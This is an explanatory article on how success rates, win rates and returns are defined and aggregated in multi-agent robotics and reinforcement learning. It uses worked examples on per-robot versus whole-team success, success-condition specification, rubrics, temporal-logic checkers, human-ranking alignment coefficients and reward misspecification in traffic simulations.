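# Validity of success metrics in multi-agent robotics and reinforcement learning

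## What a success score measures in a multi-agent task

Multi-agent robotics and multi-agent reinforcement learning study groups of robots or simulated players that act in the same place, often on the same job. Examples include warehouse robots that share aisles, drones that search a building together and game characters that fight on the same side. Researchers usually compare these teams, and the algorithms that train them, by a single number, such as a success rate, a win rate or an average reward. That number summarizes the behavior of several machines over many time steps, many attempts and often several different tasks. Its validity is how well it supports a claim such as "these robots can search a building together."

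### The standard model of a cooperative task

An agent is a robot or simulated player that chooses its own actions. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it observes. In reinforcement learning, a program learns the policy by trial and error, adjusting it towards actions that have earned more reward. An episode is one attempt at the task, from a starting state to a stopping condition such as completion or a time limit. In a cooperative task, the agents usually receive a team reward, which is a single reward given to every agent for their joint result. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode.

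Most research on cooperation under partial information uses the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. *Coordination Matters* (Cardei, Landers and Doryab, 2026), a study of how to evaluate cooperating agents, defines it in the usual way. At each time step the world is in some state *s*, which includes everything relevant to the task, such as the positions of the robots and boxes. Each agent receives an observation, which may reveal only a small part of that state, and picks an action. The agents' actions together form the joint action **a**. A transition function then gives the probability of each possible next state, and a reward function *R*(*s*, **a**) gives the team a single shared reward.

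In the name, "decentralised" means that each agent acts on its own history of observations and actions, and "partially observable" means that this history may leave out things the agent needs to know. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the joint action. One example is blind navigation, a task in *Evaluating and Improving Graph-based Explanation Methods for Multi-Agent Coordination* (Kailas, Jain and Ravichandar, 2025). Three to five simulated robots must each drive to an assigned place without hitting one another. Each robot senses only its own position, velocity and goal, so it can learn where its teammates are only from their messages.

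Training looks for the joint policy π, one policy per agent, with the highest expected return:

*J*(π) = E[ *R*₀ + γ*R*₁ + γ²*R*₂ + … ]

Here *R*₀, *R*₁ and so on are the team rewards at successive steps, and γ is a discount factor, at least 0 and below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. E is the average over everything left to chance. *J* is therefore an aggregate score for the whole team and doesn't show which agent did what.

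### The training reward and the evaluation metric

Designers shape a training reward to help a policy learn, while a success metric should measure what the finished policy achieves. In *Collaborative Task and Path Planning for Heterogeneous Robotic Teams using Multi-Agent PPO*, Rubio, Richter and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots with different skills to deal with targets on a grid, as a model of planetary exploration. The task is complete when no unsolved target remains. The training reward, however, is a weighted sum of six terms. Each robot receives a small reward for being near a target that matches its skills, and every robot receives a reward when the team solves a target. There are penalties for stepping on a target that the robot has no skill for, for each move, and for time while targets remain, and there is a bonus for finishing all the targets. The first phase of training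 omitted the move and time penalties because with them the robots could learn to stand still.

The weighted total alone does not show whether the team finished the job. One robot's reward does not measure its work either, because every robot receives the reward for a solved target, whether or not it contributed. The reward is shared this way to prevent competition within the team.

Discounting causes a smaller mismatch. In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, a guide to running experiments, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) use a maze in which the only reward is 1 for reaching the goal and γ is 0.99. An agent that reaches the goal in 15 to 17 steps earns a return of about 0.84 to 0.86, and one that needs 200 steps earns about 0.13. Both would count equally toward a success rate. Patterson and colleagues hold that the performance metric should be the undiscounted return when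 the discount is only part of the learning algorithm and not of the task.

Some researchers keep the training reward separate from the success metric. *SOLE-R1* (2026) trains a robot with rewards from a model that reasons over video, but it calculates the success rate from ground-truth signals that neither the policy nor the reward model receives. Many papers instead report the training return as the result, so any fault in the reward carries over into the score.

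### Averaging over agents, time, episodes and tasks

Kailas and colleagues sum the reward over time and then average it over the robots, so a strong robot's surplus can offset a weak robot's failure. Averaging is one of several options. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a survey of the field, contrasts total welfare with criteria that focus on the worst-off agents. If three robots in a team earn 1 and the fourth earns 0, the mean is 0.75 and the minimum is 0.

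The return adds up rewards step by step, so a steady performance and a late rush can have the same return. A pass-or-fail test also reduces a whole episode to one verdict, which can depend on when success is checked. *Where Paths Collide* (2025), a survey of route planning for many robots at once, gives a definition that checks whether each agent is at its goal at the final time step. The evaluators in *OpenRUA* (2026), a study of robot manipulation, accept an episode if its success condition holds at any step, and keep that verdict even if the state changes afterwards. In a hypothetical episode, a robot reaches its goal at step 40, but a teammate pushes it off at step 45 and it stays off until the end. That robot succeeds under the any-step rule and fails under the final-step rule.

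When chance affects the outcome, one episode is weak evidence of how well a team performs, so evaluators run many. *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2022) surveys 75 papers on cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL). Most commonly, researchers paused training every 10,000 time steps and ran 32 evaluation episodes. They aggregated the results over episodes and then over independent training runs, since the same algorithm can produce a different policy each time it is trained. The second aggregation can hide large differences between runs. Suppose four training runs produce teams that win every episode and a fifth produces a team that wins none. The mean win rate is 80%, the same as if all five teams had each won 80% of their episodes, and the median is 100%. In the early years of the survey's data,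 papers used only the mean, and use of the median spread from 2019.

A benchmark usually contains several tasks, and its overall score depends on which tasks are averaged and how they are weighted. *OpenRUA* averages over the 50 tasks of a benchmark called RoboCasa365, which fall into groups of 18, 16 and 16, so the first group carries 36% of the weight. The selection of tasks can matter more than the weights. Gorsane and colleagues examined the published data from the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a benchmark in which a team of simulated combat units fights an opposing group on various maps. Over all 14 maps in those data, the algorithm QMIX outperformed another, VDN. They then used the same data but kept only two easy, two medium and two hard maps, a common spread in the literature. The difference in performance disappeared, and VDN appeared to learn from less experience than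 QMIX.

An evaluator can apply a pass-or-fail test to each robot and then average the results over robots, or apply it to the team as a whole and then average over episodes. Papers call both figures a success rate, although the choice of method changes the result.

### What "success rate" can mean

*Where Paths Collide* defines the success rate as the share of agents at their goals, and Kailas and colleagues use the same definition. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Path Finding* (2021), also on route planning, instead defines it as the share of problem instances that the algorithm solves within the time limit. An instance with even one unserved robot counts as unsolved. The win rate in SMAC also measures the success of the whole team, as the share of evaluation episodes in which the agents defeat every enemy unit in time.

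Other definitions count goals instead of agents. In *HM3D-M3*, Ding, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark in which two to four simulated robots search a building for three to five objects. Their success rate is the fraction of objects the team finds, whichever robot finds them. They decided against counting only the episodes in which the team finds every object, because current methods do this so rarely that the rate would be near zero and hide partial progress. Their best method found 41.0% of the objects. If a team had an independent 41% chance of finding each object, which is a simplification, it would find all of three objects in about 7% of episodes and all of five in about 1%. Ding and colleagues also point to earlier evaluations of multi-robot search that count success as soon as any one robot arrives.

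The table shows how much the success score can differ between these definitions for four robots, each with its own goal. All the cases are invented.

| How the failures fall | Share of robots that succeed | Episodes in which all four succeed | Episodes in which at least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each robot succeeds 90% of the time, independently | 90% | 65.6% | 99.99% |
| All four succeed together in 90% of episodes and fail together in the rest | 90% | 90% | 90% |
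| Exactly one robot fails in 40% of episodes, and none in the rest | 90% | 60% | 100% |
| Each robot succeeds 75% of the time, independently | 75% | 31.6% | 99.6% |
| Three robots always succeed and one never does | 75% | 0% | 100% |

The 65.6% figure is 0.9 to the fourth power, which assumes that the robots fail independently. That assumption is convenient but often poor for robots that share a space, since one stuck robot can block a corridor for the others. Without it, a per-robot rate of 90% is compatible with any whole-team rate from 60% to 90%. Four robots at 90% produce an average of 0.4 robot failures per episode. The whole-team rate is 60% if no two failures occur in the same episode, because 40% of episodes then contain a failure. It is 90% if all four robots always fail together, because only 10% of episodes then contain failures. At a per-robot rate of 75%, there is an average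 of one failure per episode, and the whole-team rate can be anything from 0% to 75%.

Whole-team success also depends on team size. If each robot succeeds independently in 90% of episodes, a team of ten has all its robots succeed in 34.9% of episodes, and a team of twenty in 12.2%. A fall in whole-team success as teams grow is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that the robots coordinate less well.

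The right success rate depends on the task. If four robots each deliver a separate parcel and three succeed, the team has achieved roughly three quarters of the full result, and the per-robot rate describes that fairly. But if the four have to carry a table through a door together and one never lifts its corner, the table doesn't leave the room, and a per-robot rate of three quarters overstates the result.

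### Validity and reliability

Validity is the degree to which a score supports a claim based on it. The idea comes from psychological testing, where testers cannot observe a trait such as intelligence directly and have to measure a proxy, something that stands in for it. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) apply the same definition to artificial intelligence benchmarks, which have construct validity to the extent that their scores are evidence for claims about the ability in question. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2023), which follows the psychologist Samuel Messick, emphasizes the inference drawn from a score rather than the test itself. The 75% in the last row of the table can therefore be good evidence for a claim about parcels but poor evidence for a claim about tables.

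Reliability is separate from validity. A score is reliable if repeating the measurement would give nearly the same number. For the team of four independent robots at 90%, the whole-team rate from ten episodes has a standard error, or typical chance deviation, of about 15 percentage points. With 1,000 episodes, it falls to about 1.5 points. Running more episodes only makes the estimate more precise, and researchers commonly express that precision as a confidence interval. The team with one robot that never succeeds has a per-robot rate of exactly 75% in every episode, so the estimate has no chance error. However many episodes are run, that rate is not evidence that the team can do a job that needs all four robots.

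Recent work on AI evaluation also separates reliability from validity. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) treats reliability as necessary but insufficient, because a benchmark can give reproducible scores while covering only part of what it is meant to measure. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, argues that if human and automated judges all rate the output of a distorted simulation, their full agreement is a highly reliable measurement of the wrong thing. Simulated robot benchmarks mostly replace judges with a success checker, a hand-written rule that reads the simulator's state. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (2026) describes a checker that passes a robot for lifting a bottle 3 cm off the table, even though the instruction was to shake the bottle and the robot has not done so. The checker gives the same result for the same episode every time, so it is reliable even though it does not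 test whether the robot shook the bottle.

A success score can also be valid for a narrow ability but not for a broader one. Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* that a robotics score measures success under one fixed setup, while researchers routinely treat it as evidence of general skill. When they randomised the block positions in the CALVIN benchmark, staying within the range seen in training, every policy they tested did worse. The original scores were valid measurements of performance with the blocks in their usual places.

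The distinction also applies to teams, but the percentages in these studies do not, because the studies concern language models and robot manipulation, mostly with a single robot. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* points out that the success of one agent's policy depends on the policies of the others, which makes any individual assessment hard to interpret. If a robot reaches its goal 90% of the time with three particular teammates, that figure describes its performance with those teammates, and a claim about the robot alone needs more evidence.

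### What researchers have reported

Gorsane and colleagues compiled the fullest record of which metrics researchers use, though it is now of historical interest. They annotated 75 papers on cooperative multi-agent learning published from 2016 to April 2022, and reported that 50% used win rate as the metric, 31.3% used return and 14.6% used reward. The papers tested their agents in 29 simulated environments. Of these, 19 had only one type of metric, so readers have no other type to check it against. The choice of metric depended largely on the environment. Win rate was the metric in 80.9% of the recorded results from SMAC, which 37 of the papers used, whereas results from a set of simpler particle environments more often used return or reward.

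The papers handled reliability little better than validity. Of the 75, 26 gave no measure of how much results varied, and one used a statistical test. Language-model benchmarks have similar weaknesses. Of the 445 that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 53.4% had some evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

Singh, Mahjoub and colleagues (2023), in *How much can change in a year?*, extended the survey with 29 papers from April to December 2022, a small sample for a trend. They saw a welcome move towards harder SMAC maps, but the reporting of spread had not meaningfully changed, and a fifth of the new papers did not state how they had aggregated their results. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) found the same narrow range of metrics. Every method it covers for games with a shared team reward had been evaluated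 by that reward or by win rate.

No later count of comparable scope has replaced the 2022 survey, and Cardei and colleagues still cite it in 2026 as evidence that return, reward and win rate are the dominant metrics. In their own experiments, they used a simulated task where agents divide up jobs at different locations, and added an explicit penalty for two agents choosing the same job. The penalty changed how the agents coordinated but hardly changed the task return, so return alone would have shown little of the difference.

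## Stating the intended task and its success conditions

Cardei and colleagues found that agents can change how they coordinate while the return hardly changes. This is a flaw in the return only if someone meant it to reflect coordination. An evaluator therefore starts by writing down the claim that the score is meant to support. The success condition, the test that determines whether an episode counts as a success, follows from that claim.

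### From a claim to a success condition

When a task is loosely worded, people who watch the same episode can disagree about whether it succeeded. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) describe how three of them watched a robot pour ice from a cup into a sink. The robot emptied the cup, wavered above the table for a few seconds, then put the cup down and tipped it over. Two of the three judged the episode a failure and the third a success. The instruction "pour the ice into the sink" doesn't specify how the cup should end up, so their more careful version requires the robot to pick up the cup, pour all the ice cubes into the sink and put the cup back without tipping it over. They recommend that the designer of the behavior write the criteria and that somebody else apply them, since a newcomer is more likely to notice what the wording leaves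 out.

A complete success condition specifies the required final state, the conditions that must hold throughout the episode, the stopping rule and the forbidden outcomes. The stopping rule determines when the episode ends and when the evaluator checks the final state. If a forbidden outcome occurs, the episode fails regardless of its final state. Forbidding an outcome is logically the same as requiring its absence throughout the episode, but a separate list is useful because it makes the evaluator consider harms unrelated to completing the task.

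In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) started a trained car last in a field of 20 and scored it by its finishing position after four laps. Some cars gained places by taking illegal shortcuts, so the researchers added success conditions that limited the time a car could spend touching other cars or off the course, and ranked last any car that exceeded them. All ten final policies stayed within the limits when a human gave feedback during reward design, but only three of ten did when a language model replaced the human. Ma and colleagues set the limits at the worst values among five copies of an existing expert-designed agent, and they acknowledge that this favors that agent in the comparison.

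The following specification is for an invented task, in which four robots carry parcels from a shelf to a loading bay.

| Part | Parcel task (invented) |
|---|---|
| Claim | The four robots can clear the shelf fast enough for the next truck |
| Final state | At least 18 of the 20 parcels are in the loading bay, and no robot is still holding them |
| Conditions throughout | Every robot stays at least half a meter from every other robot |
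| Stopping rule | The episode ends after ten minutes, and the evaluator counts the parcels then |
| Forbidden outcomes | A robot touches a person, or a parcel blocks the emergency exit |

Suppose a round trip takes 30 seconds, so one robot can make 20 trips in ten minutes. Under policy A, the four robots share the parcels, while under policy B, one robot carries them all and the other three stay parked. Both policies deliver 19 parcels and break no rule, so both pass.

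Policy B is acceptable for the claim in the table, because the truck leaves on time and the three parked robots use little power and rarely get in the way. But if the evaluator wants to claim that the robots cooperate, the same behavior is degenerate, meaning that it earns a good score without doing the intended task. To study cooperation, the evaluator can either measure how the robots share the work, which a later section covers, or redesign the task so that a lone robot can't pass.

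### Making cooperation necessary

Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *MAWAM*, give a formal version of the redesign. They describe each robot *k* by its capabilities *E*ₖ: what it can observe, where it can reach and what it can move or hold. *V* is the goal, and Feas(*V*; *E*) is 1 if a single agent with capabilities *E* could achieve the goal alone and 0 if it could not. A task is multi-agent-necessary if

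Feas(*V*; *E*ₖ) = 0 for every robot *k*, and Feas(*V*; *E*₁ ∪ … ∪ *E*_N) = 1.

The union in the second condition stands for the team's combined cameras, reach and arms. No single robot is enough for the task, but the whole team is.

To test the first condition, they take the scripted planner that solves the task with the full team and have it plan for one robot, with the goal unchanged. If the lone robot fails, they give it the information from its partner's cameras, then access to the partner's workspace, and finally the partner's arms. The first addition that makes the task solvable shows what the robot lacked. In one of their tasks, a robot must hold a spring-loaded cabinet door open while another uses both arms to put a pot inside. A lone robot can do this only with the partner's arms as well as its own. A planner's failure is good evidence that one robot can't do the task, but not proof.

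The parcel task currently fails the test because one robot can deliver 20 parcels. If the shelf were further away and a round trip took 110 seconds, each robot could make only five trips in ten minutes. Three robots could then deliver only 15 parcels, so the team would need all four to deliver 20, and Policy B would deliver five.

Tang and colleagues mean their definition to exclude tasks that a second robot only speeds up, such as clearing a table in parallel. The longer trip therefore passes their test only if the ten-minute limit is part of the goal. Even then, it requires four working robots but little coordination, since each could clear its own section of the shelf. The definition also requires only that no single robot can do the whole task, so a four-robot task could count as multi-agent-necessary even if two robots could do all the work while the other two stayed parked. This problem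 doesn't arise in their own tasks, which all use two robots. An evaluator with a larger team should also check that the task can't be done with any one robot removed.

The benchmark MA-Bench has seven simulated tasks and scores each episode against two sets of milestones. Role milestones cover each robot's own part, such as grasping the door handle. Collaboration milestones cover what the robots must achieve jointly, such as keeping the door open for as long as the partner's arms are inside. Each score is the share of milestones reached, averaged over episodes. An episode counts as a joint success only if the team reaches every milestone in both sets.

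The table compares two systems over 100 trials per task. In the baseline, each robot runs its own copy of LingBot-VA, a model that predicts future video from that robot's cameras and derives actions from the prediction. MAWAM extends LingBot-VA so that the robots predict a shared future before each one acts.

| Task | Separate robots: role | Collaboration | Joint success | MAWAM: role | Collaboration | Joint success |
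|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of seven tasks | 81.9% | 60.6% | 52.0% | 94.3% | 87.2% | 82.7% |
| Find the common color | 98.8% | 12.5% | 11.0% | 100% | 66.5% | 63.0% |
| Lift a tray and pour out food | 85.3% | 67.0% | 41.0% | 100% | 95.5% | 91.0% |
| Pour and catch | 98.8% | 98.0% | 97.0% | 85.8% | 86.0% | 83.0% |

The separate scores are most informative for the common-color task. Each robot sees three blocks that its partner can't see, the two sets share exactly one color, and each robot must pick the block of that color. The role score shows that the separate robots handled blocks almost perfectly, so grasping was not the problem. They succeeded jointly in 11% of trials, which is the rate expected if each robot picked a block at random (one in nine).

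The published role milestones for this task include touching only the shared-color block. If the evaluator program had applied that milestone as written, the 98.8% role score would mean that both robots chose correctly in about 95% of trials, which is incompatible with 11% joint success. The program probably gave credit for handling any block, so milestones need the same checking as any other success condition.

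In "Pour and catch," one robot tips a hopper while another follows the falling stream with a cup. The task requires two robots at the same time, yet the separate robots succeeded in 97% of trials and beat MAWAM. A multi-agent-necessary task needs more than one robot, but the robots may not need to share information or plan together. A high score on such a task supports a claim about joint performance but provides little evidence about communication. Tang and colleagues also tested three tasks on physical robots, with 20 trials each. MAWAM succeeded in 63.3% of those trials and the separate robots in 13.3%.

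### Sub-goal rubrics

Milestones are also useful when the task clearly requires the robots to work together, because they show where an attempt failed. On physical robots, a person often has to record them, and Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend using a rubric, a list of yes-or-no questions that the evaluator answers for each episode. In one of their tasks, two robot arms each pick up a spatula, then the right arm flips a pancake and the left arm lifts it onto a plate. The researchers compared three policies trained on the same human demonstrations.

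| Question | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did both arms pick up their spatulas? | 18 of 18 | 17 of 17 | 23 of 23 |
| Did the robot flip the pancake? | 18 of 18 | 16 of 17 | 23 of 23 |
| Did the robot pick up the pancake? | 15 of 18 | 12 of 17 | 5 of 23 |
| Did the whole task succeed? | 15 of 18 | 11 of 17 | 4 of 23 |

These pancake policies are separate from the invented parcel policies A and B. The rubric shows that policy C picked up both spatulas and flipped the pancake every time, and that nearly all its failures came when it tried to lift the pancake. Someone who wants to improve the policy therefore knows to work on the lifting step. The overall success rate of 17% doesn't identify that step, and on its own it suggests that the policy can hardly do anything.

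Policy C is not good at serving pancakes, but it would score 74 of 92, or 80%, if an evaluator counted the two spatulas, the flip and the lift as four equal sub-goals. That score would overstate how well it serves pancakes, because three of the four sub-goals come before the hard part. Kress-Gazit and colleagues use the rubric alongside the success rate, and the separate answers are more useful than any total. An evaluator should also write the questions before seeing the episodes, because afterwards it is easy to find a sub-goal that a favored policy happened to reach.

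### Rules that a computer can check

In simulation, a program can check conditions at every time step, including ones that a person would struggle to judge by eye. Mensah and Kress-Gazit (2026), in *SPECOLA*, present a tool that does this with signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about quantities that change over time. One of their rules is

G[0, 1 s](goal).

G requires the condition in parentheses to hold at every step of a time window, here the past second. The rule is therefore true at a given moment only if the goal has held for that whole second.

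The logic also provides a margin, called a robustness score. In one test task, a robot arm puts two mugs on two plates, and part of the goal is that each mug's center is less than 30 mm, measured horizontally, from the center of its plate. For one mug at distance *d*, the margin at any instant is 30 mm − *d*, and the margin for the whole rule is the smallest value during the past second. For example, if the mug drifts between 22 and 28 mm from the center during that second, the margin is 2 mm and the rule holds. If it drifts as far as 33 mm, the margin is −3 mm and the rule fails.

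Mensah and Kress-Gazit applied the rule to 47 episodes that the benchmark had counted as successes for the OpenVLA-OFT policy. The benchmark stops an episode as soon as the goal is true, so they reran each one and let the policy act for one more second. The goal held for the full second in only 16 of the 47. In one episode the gripper had never let go of the mug, and the robot lifted it off the plate again. Some of the other robots might have recovered with more time, so the result doesn't prove that all 31 remaining episodes were failures, but it does show how much the original score depended on the stopping rule.

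A precise rule can still have a badly chosen threshold. Another policy, π0.5, passed 45 of 50 episodes of the mug task, and its five failures all missed the threshold by less than 4 mm. In all five, both mugs were resting on their plates. By the plain meaning of the instruction, π0.5 succeeded in 100% of episodes rather than 90%, which matched the result of a policy that had appeared better.

The tool can check safety conditions in the same way. On a task that involves turning on a stove, π0.5 succeeded in all 50 episodes, but in 47 of them the contact force on the robot exceeded 140 N, a limit based on a standard for robots that work near people. Most of the violations were brief. Mensah and Kress-Gazit then wrote a rule that allowed peaks below 280 N if the force fell back under 140 N within half a second. Under this rule, violations dropped from 47 to 12. Evaluators should therefore publish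 the exact rule with the violation count.

These cases concern robots working alone, but the method also applies to teams. In the parcel task, the half-meter rule becomes G(distance between every two robots ≥ 0.5 m), with the window covering the whole episode. Its margin is the smallest gap between any two robots at any time, minus half a meter. To compute this margin, the program needs accurate robot positions, which may not be available outside a simulator, in a real warehouse. Mensah and Kress-Gazit leave physical robots, with their delayed and uncertain sensor readings, to future work.

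### Comparing the metric with people's rankings

Some intentions are hard to write as rules, even though people can tell which episodes are better. In the ranking test, people rank sample episodes from best to worst. The evaluator then ranks the same episodes by the metric and examines every pair that the two rankings order differently.

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) used two imagined episodes to find serious faults in published reward functions for training self-driving cars. In one episode, a car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. In the other, it stays safely parked. They assumed that everyone would prefer the parked car, but seven of the nine reward functions they tested gave the crash the higher return.

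The two that passed had a subtler fault, which a comparison between certain outcomes doesn't reveal. Knox and colleagues asked how likely a successful trip must be before the expected return of driving equals the return of staying parked. With *G* for the return, that probability *p* satisfies

*G*(parked) = *p* × *G*(success) + (1 − *p*) × *G*(crash).

By this test, none of the nine reward functions required driving as safe as that of a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States, which the paper roughly estimated. One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply.

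Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turned the comparison into a number, the trajectory alignment coefficient ("trajectory" here means the record of an episode):

σ = (*P* − *Q*) / √[(*P* + *Q* + *X*₀)(*P* + *Q* + *Y*₀)]

*P* is the number of pairs that the person and the metric put in the same order, and *Q* is the number they put in opposite orders. *X*₀ counts the pairs that only the metric ties, and *Y*₀ the pairs that only the person ties. The coefficient is 1 for full agreement and −1 for complete reversal.

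Their worked example, also about driving, gives a successful trip a return of 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. A risky driver who succeeds 90% of the time and crashes 10% has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, which is higher than the return for staying parked. A person would probably rank the parked car above the risky driver. The two rankings agree on the other five of the six pairs, so σ = (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Knox and colleagues' equation measures how large the fault is. With these returns, *p* is 5/6, so driving scores better than parking at any crash risk below one in six.

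The same calculation shows that whether the parcel score ranks episodes correctly depends on the claim being tested. In four invented episodes, robots that share the work deliver 20 and 17 parcels, and a lone robot delivers 19 and 12. An evaluator interested in delivery ranks the episodes by the number of parcels, while one interested in cooperation puts both shared episodes first, ranking 17 parcels delivered together above 19 delivered alone.

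| Metric | Agreement with the delivery ranking | Agreement with the cooperation ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Number of parcels delivered | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Pass or fail at 18 parcels | 0.82 | 0.41 |

The pass-or-fail test has lower coefficients partly because it gives tied scores to episodes that both evaluators can tell apart. Both metrics misorder the pair that matters most for the cooperation claim, 17 shared against 19 alone. The coefficient doesn't identify that pair, so the evaluator has to look at the individual disagreements.

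Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 people who work with reinforcement learning. Participants chose between pairs of reward functions for a small grid world in which an agent has to find food and water. They picked the function that trained better agents in 65% of cases when they saw only the reward functions, and in 93% when they also saw the coefficient. They also reported a lower mental workload with the coefficient. However, the "expert" ranking of 12 episodes came from the task's own evaluation metric rather than from a person. The study shows that the coefficient helps people choose a reward that matches a known standard, but it does not show how well the method works with real and inconsistent opinions.

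A follow-up study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), had another 11 practitioners tune the eight weights of a reward function for landing a simulated spacecraft. The preferences were human judgments from one of the researchers, who had compared 148 pairs of video clips. Agents trained on the resulting rewards touched down on the landing pad in 63% of attempts when the participants had seen the coefficient, and in 20% when they had not. The difference was statistically significant, but its size is uncertain because the groups had only six and five members.

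The test also needs enough comparisons and suitable episodes. In the racing study, Ma and colleagues found that the coefficient needed about 100 comparisons before it predicted clearly better than chance which reward functions would produce the preferred drivers. An AI model made those comparisons by judging recorded races. Human judges of the same kind of race agreed with one another 78.5% of the time, so a metric can't be expected to match all of them. Muslimani and colleagues recommend sampling episodes with visibly different behavior. If every parcel episode in the sample shows four busy robots, we can't tell from even a perfect coefficient how the metric scores an episode in which three are parked.

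### The case for scoring only the outcome

Milestones, rubrics and rankings all reflect someone's idea of how the task should be done. Researchers in evolutionary robotics, who breed robot controllers by repeatedly selecting and altering the best performers, have argued for leaving that idea out. *Fitness functions in evolutionary robotics* (Nelson, Barlow and Doitsidis, 2009) surveys the scores that the field uses for selection and sorts them by how much prior knowledge of the solution each contains. Aggregate fitness functions, at the low end, measure only whether or how far the robot completed the task. For a robot that gathers objects and takes them to a nest, such a function counts the objects at the nest when the trial ends, which makes it the same kind of score as the parcel count.

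They argue that a designer who rewards particular behaviors gets those behaviors. If the designer wants robots to avoid obstacles and rewards them for turning whenever the front sensors detect something close, the robots learn to turn when their front sensors respond, which is not quite the same as learning to avoid obstacles. They may also never find a better method that the designer hadn't thought of. Nelson and colleagues point out that several of the most complex behaviors in their survey evolved under scores that used relatively little prior knowledge, although other researchers had used elaborate hand-made scores for comparable tasks. For robot groups, evolution also spares the designer from working out by hand which individual behaviors will produce the desired group behavior, according to *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search* (2013).

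On this view, policy B needs no correction. The designer asked for delivered parcels, and the robots found a low-effort way to deliver them. An evaluator who objects to the parked robots is enforcing a preference about method that was not part of the task.

Nelson and colleagues themselves describe the main practical difficulty with outcome-only training, known as the bootstrap problem. If no controller in the first generation can deliver even one object, all of them score zero and selection can't favor any of them. Researchers get around this by starting with easier surroundings, or by using a more detailed score until the robots reach basic competence. But this problem and much of the argument about bias concern training. A rubric that an evaluator applies to a finished policy can't have narrowed what that policy learned, unless the developers also used the rubric to train or select it.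 An evaluator can therefore accept the case for outcome-only training and still record milestones afterwards.

The argument is stronger against evaluators who define success to include a preferred method. Tang and colleagues count a joint success only when the team reaches every role and collaboration milestone, so a team that put the pot in the cabinet by dividing the work in an unforeseen way would count as a failure. Reporting how often the team achieved the goal by any method, alongside the stricter figure, would reveal such cases.

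Knox and colleagues agree that a designer should specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them. They found that at least 13 of 19 publications on self-driving broke this rule, for example by rewarding a car for keeping to the center of its lane. They also warn that a score doesn't reflect outcomes it leaves out. If an outcome score omits collisions, a safe delivery and a dangerous one can score the same. Adding collisions to the score would distinguish them without prescribing a method. One multi-robot study in Nelson and colleagues' survey also counted a failure in its score. Linked robots had to cross an arena with holes, and the whole group scored zero if any robot fell in.

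Cooperation can also be part of the outcome if the claim is about cooperation. In that case, the longer parcel route is the less intrusive remedy, because it keeps the plain count of parcels and lets the robots organize the work in any way. If a condition on behavior is unavoidable, it should describe the physical requirement, not the designer's script. Tang and colleagues learned this while building the cabinet task. An early version of their checker tested for the named phases of the scripted demonstration and rejected valid runs with different timing. They replaced that test with a requirement that the door stay open beyond 140 degrees, with the first robot's fingers touching it, in every frame while the second robot carries the pot. The new condition allows the timing to vary but still fails a team that lets the door swing shut.

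## How averages and totals come to reward the wrong behaviour

A sound success condition can still produce a misleading score when the evaluator combines many measurements into one number. An average can rise when small gains for most agents outweigh a large loss for one. If the score sums rewards over time, an agent can raise it by repeatedly collecting a small reward without finishing the task. These problems matter most when a learning algorithm or a developer searches for the highest score, because the search may select such behaviour.

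### Averages over agents

Suppose *N* vehicles share a highway and the score is their mean speed, (*v*₁ + … + *v*_N)/*N*. One of them is waiting on an on-ramp. If it merges, it adds its own speed *v* to the sum, but each of the other *N* − 1 vehicles has to slow down by some amount Δ. Keeping it at a standstill therefore gives the higher mean whenever

(*N* − 1)Δ > *v*.

In a hypothetical example, 20 cars are driving at 30 m/s when a 21st wants to join. If it merges, it travels at 24 m/s and the others slow to 26 m/s, so the mean speed of all 21 cars is 25.9 m/s. If it stays stopped on the ramp, the mean is 28.6 m/s. Staying on the ramp gives the higher mean whenever merging would slow the others by more than 1.2 m/s.

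Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, produced this behavior in a traffic simulator. Most of the cars followed a standard model of human driving, and a learned policy controlled the acceleration of the rest. The true objective combined short commutes with gentle acceleration, but they deliberately replaced the commute term with mean speed and trained policies with neural networks of different sizes. Policies with smaller networks merged into traffic and slowed the other cars slightly. Those with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp, which raised the mean speed but also raised the mean commute time, because the people in those cars were stuck there.

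Pan and colleagues could see the problem because they had designed the flawed reward themselves and calculated both it and the true reward for every policy. Someone with only the mean speed would have seen an improvement. They also tested whether a program could flag the bad policies without the true reward, by comparing each policy's actions with those of a small, trusted policy. They had 23 policies for this proxy and had labeled seven as problematic. Two of their three detectors ranked a random problematic policy above a random acceptable one 53% and 55% of the time, where chance would give 50%, and the third did so 71% of the time.

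In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) measured the divergence in the same merging task. They compared several ways of training from a base policy that imitates human driving. The true reward is the negative of commute time, so values closer to zero are better.

| Policy | Median true reward over five training runs (thousands) |
|---|---|
| Base policy that imitates human drivers | −2.28 |
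| Trained on mean speed | −57.38 |
| Trained on mean speed, with a penalty for departing from the base policy | −1.15 |
| Trained on commute time itself | −0.93 |

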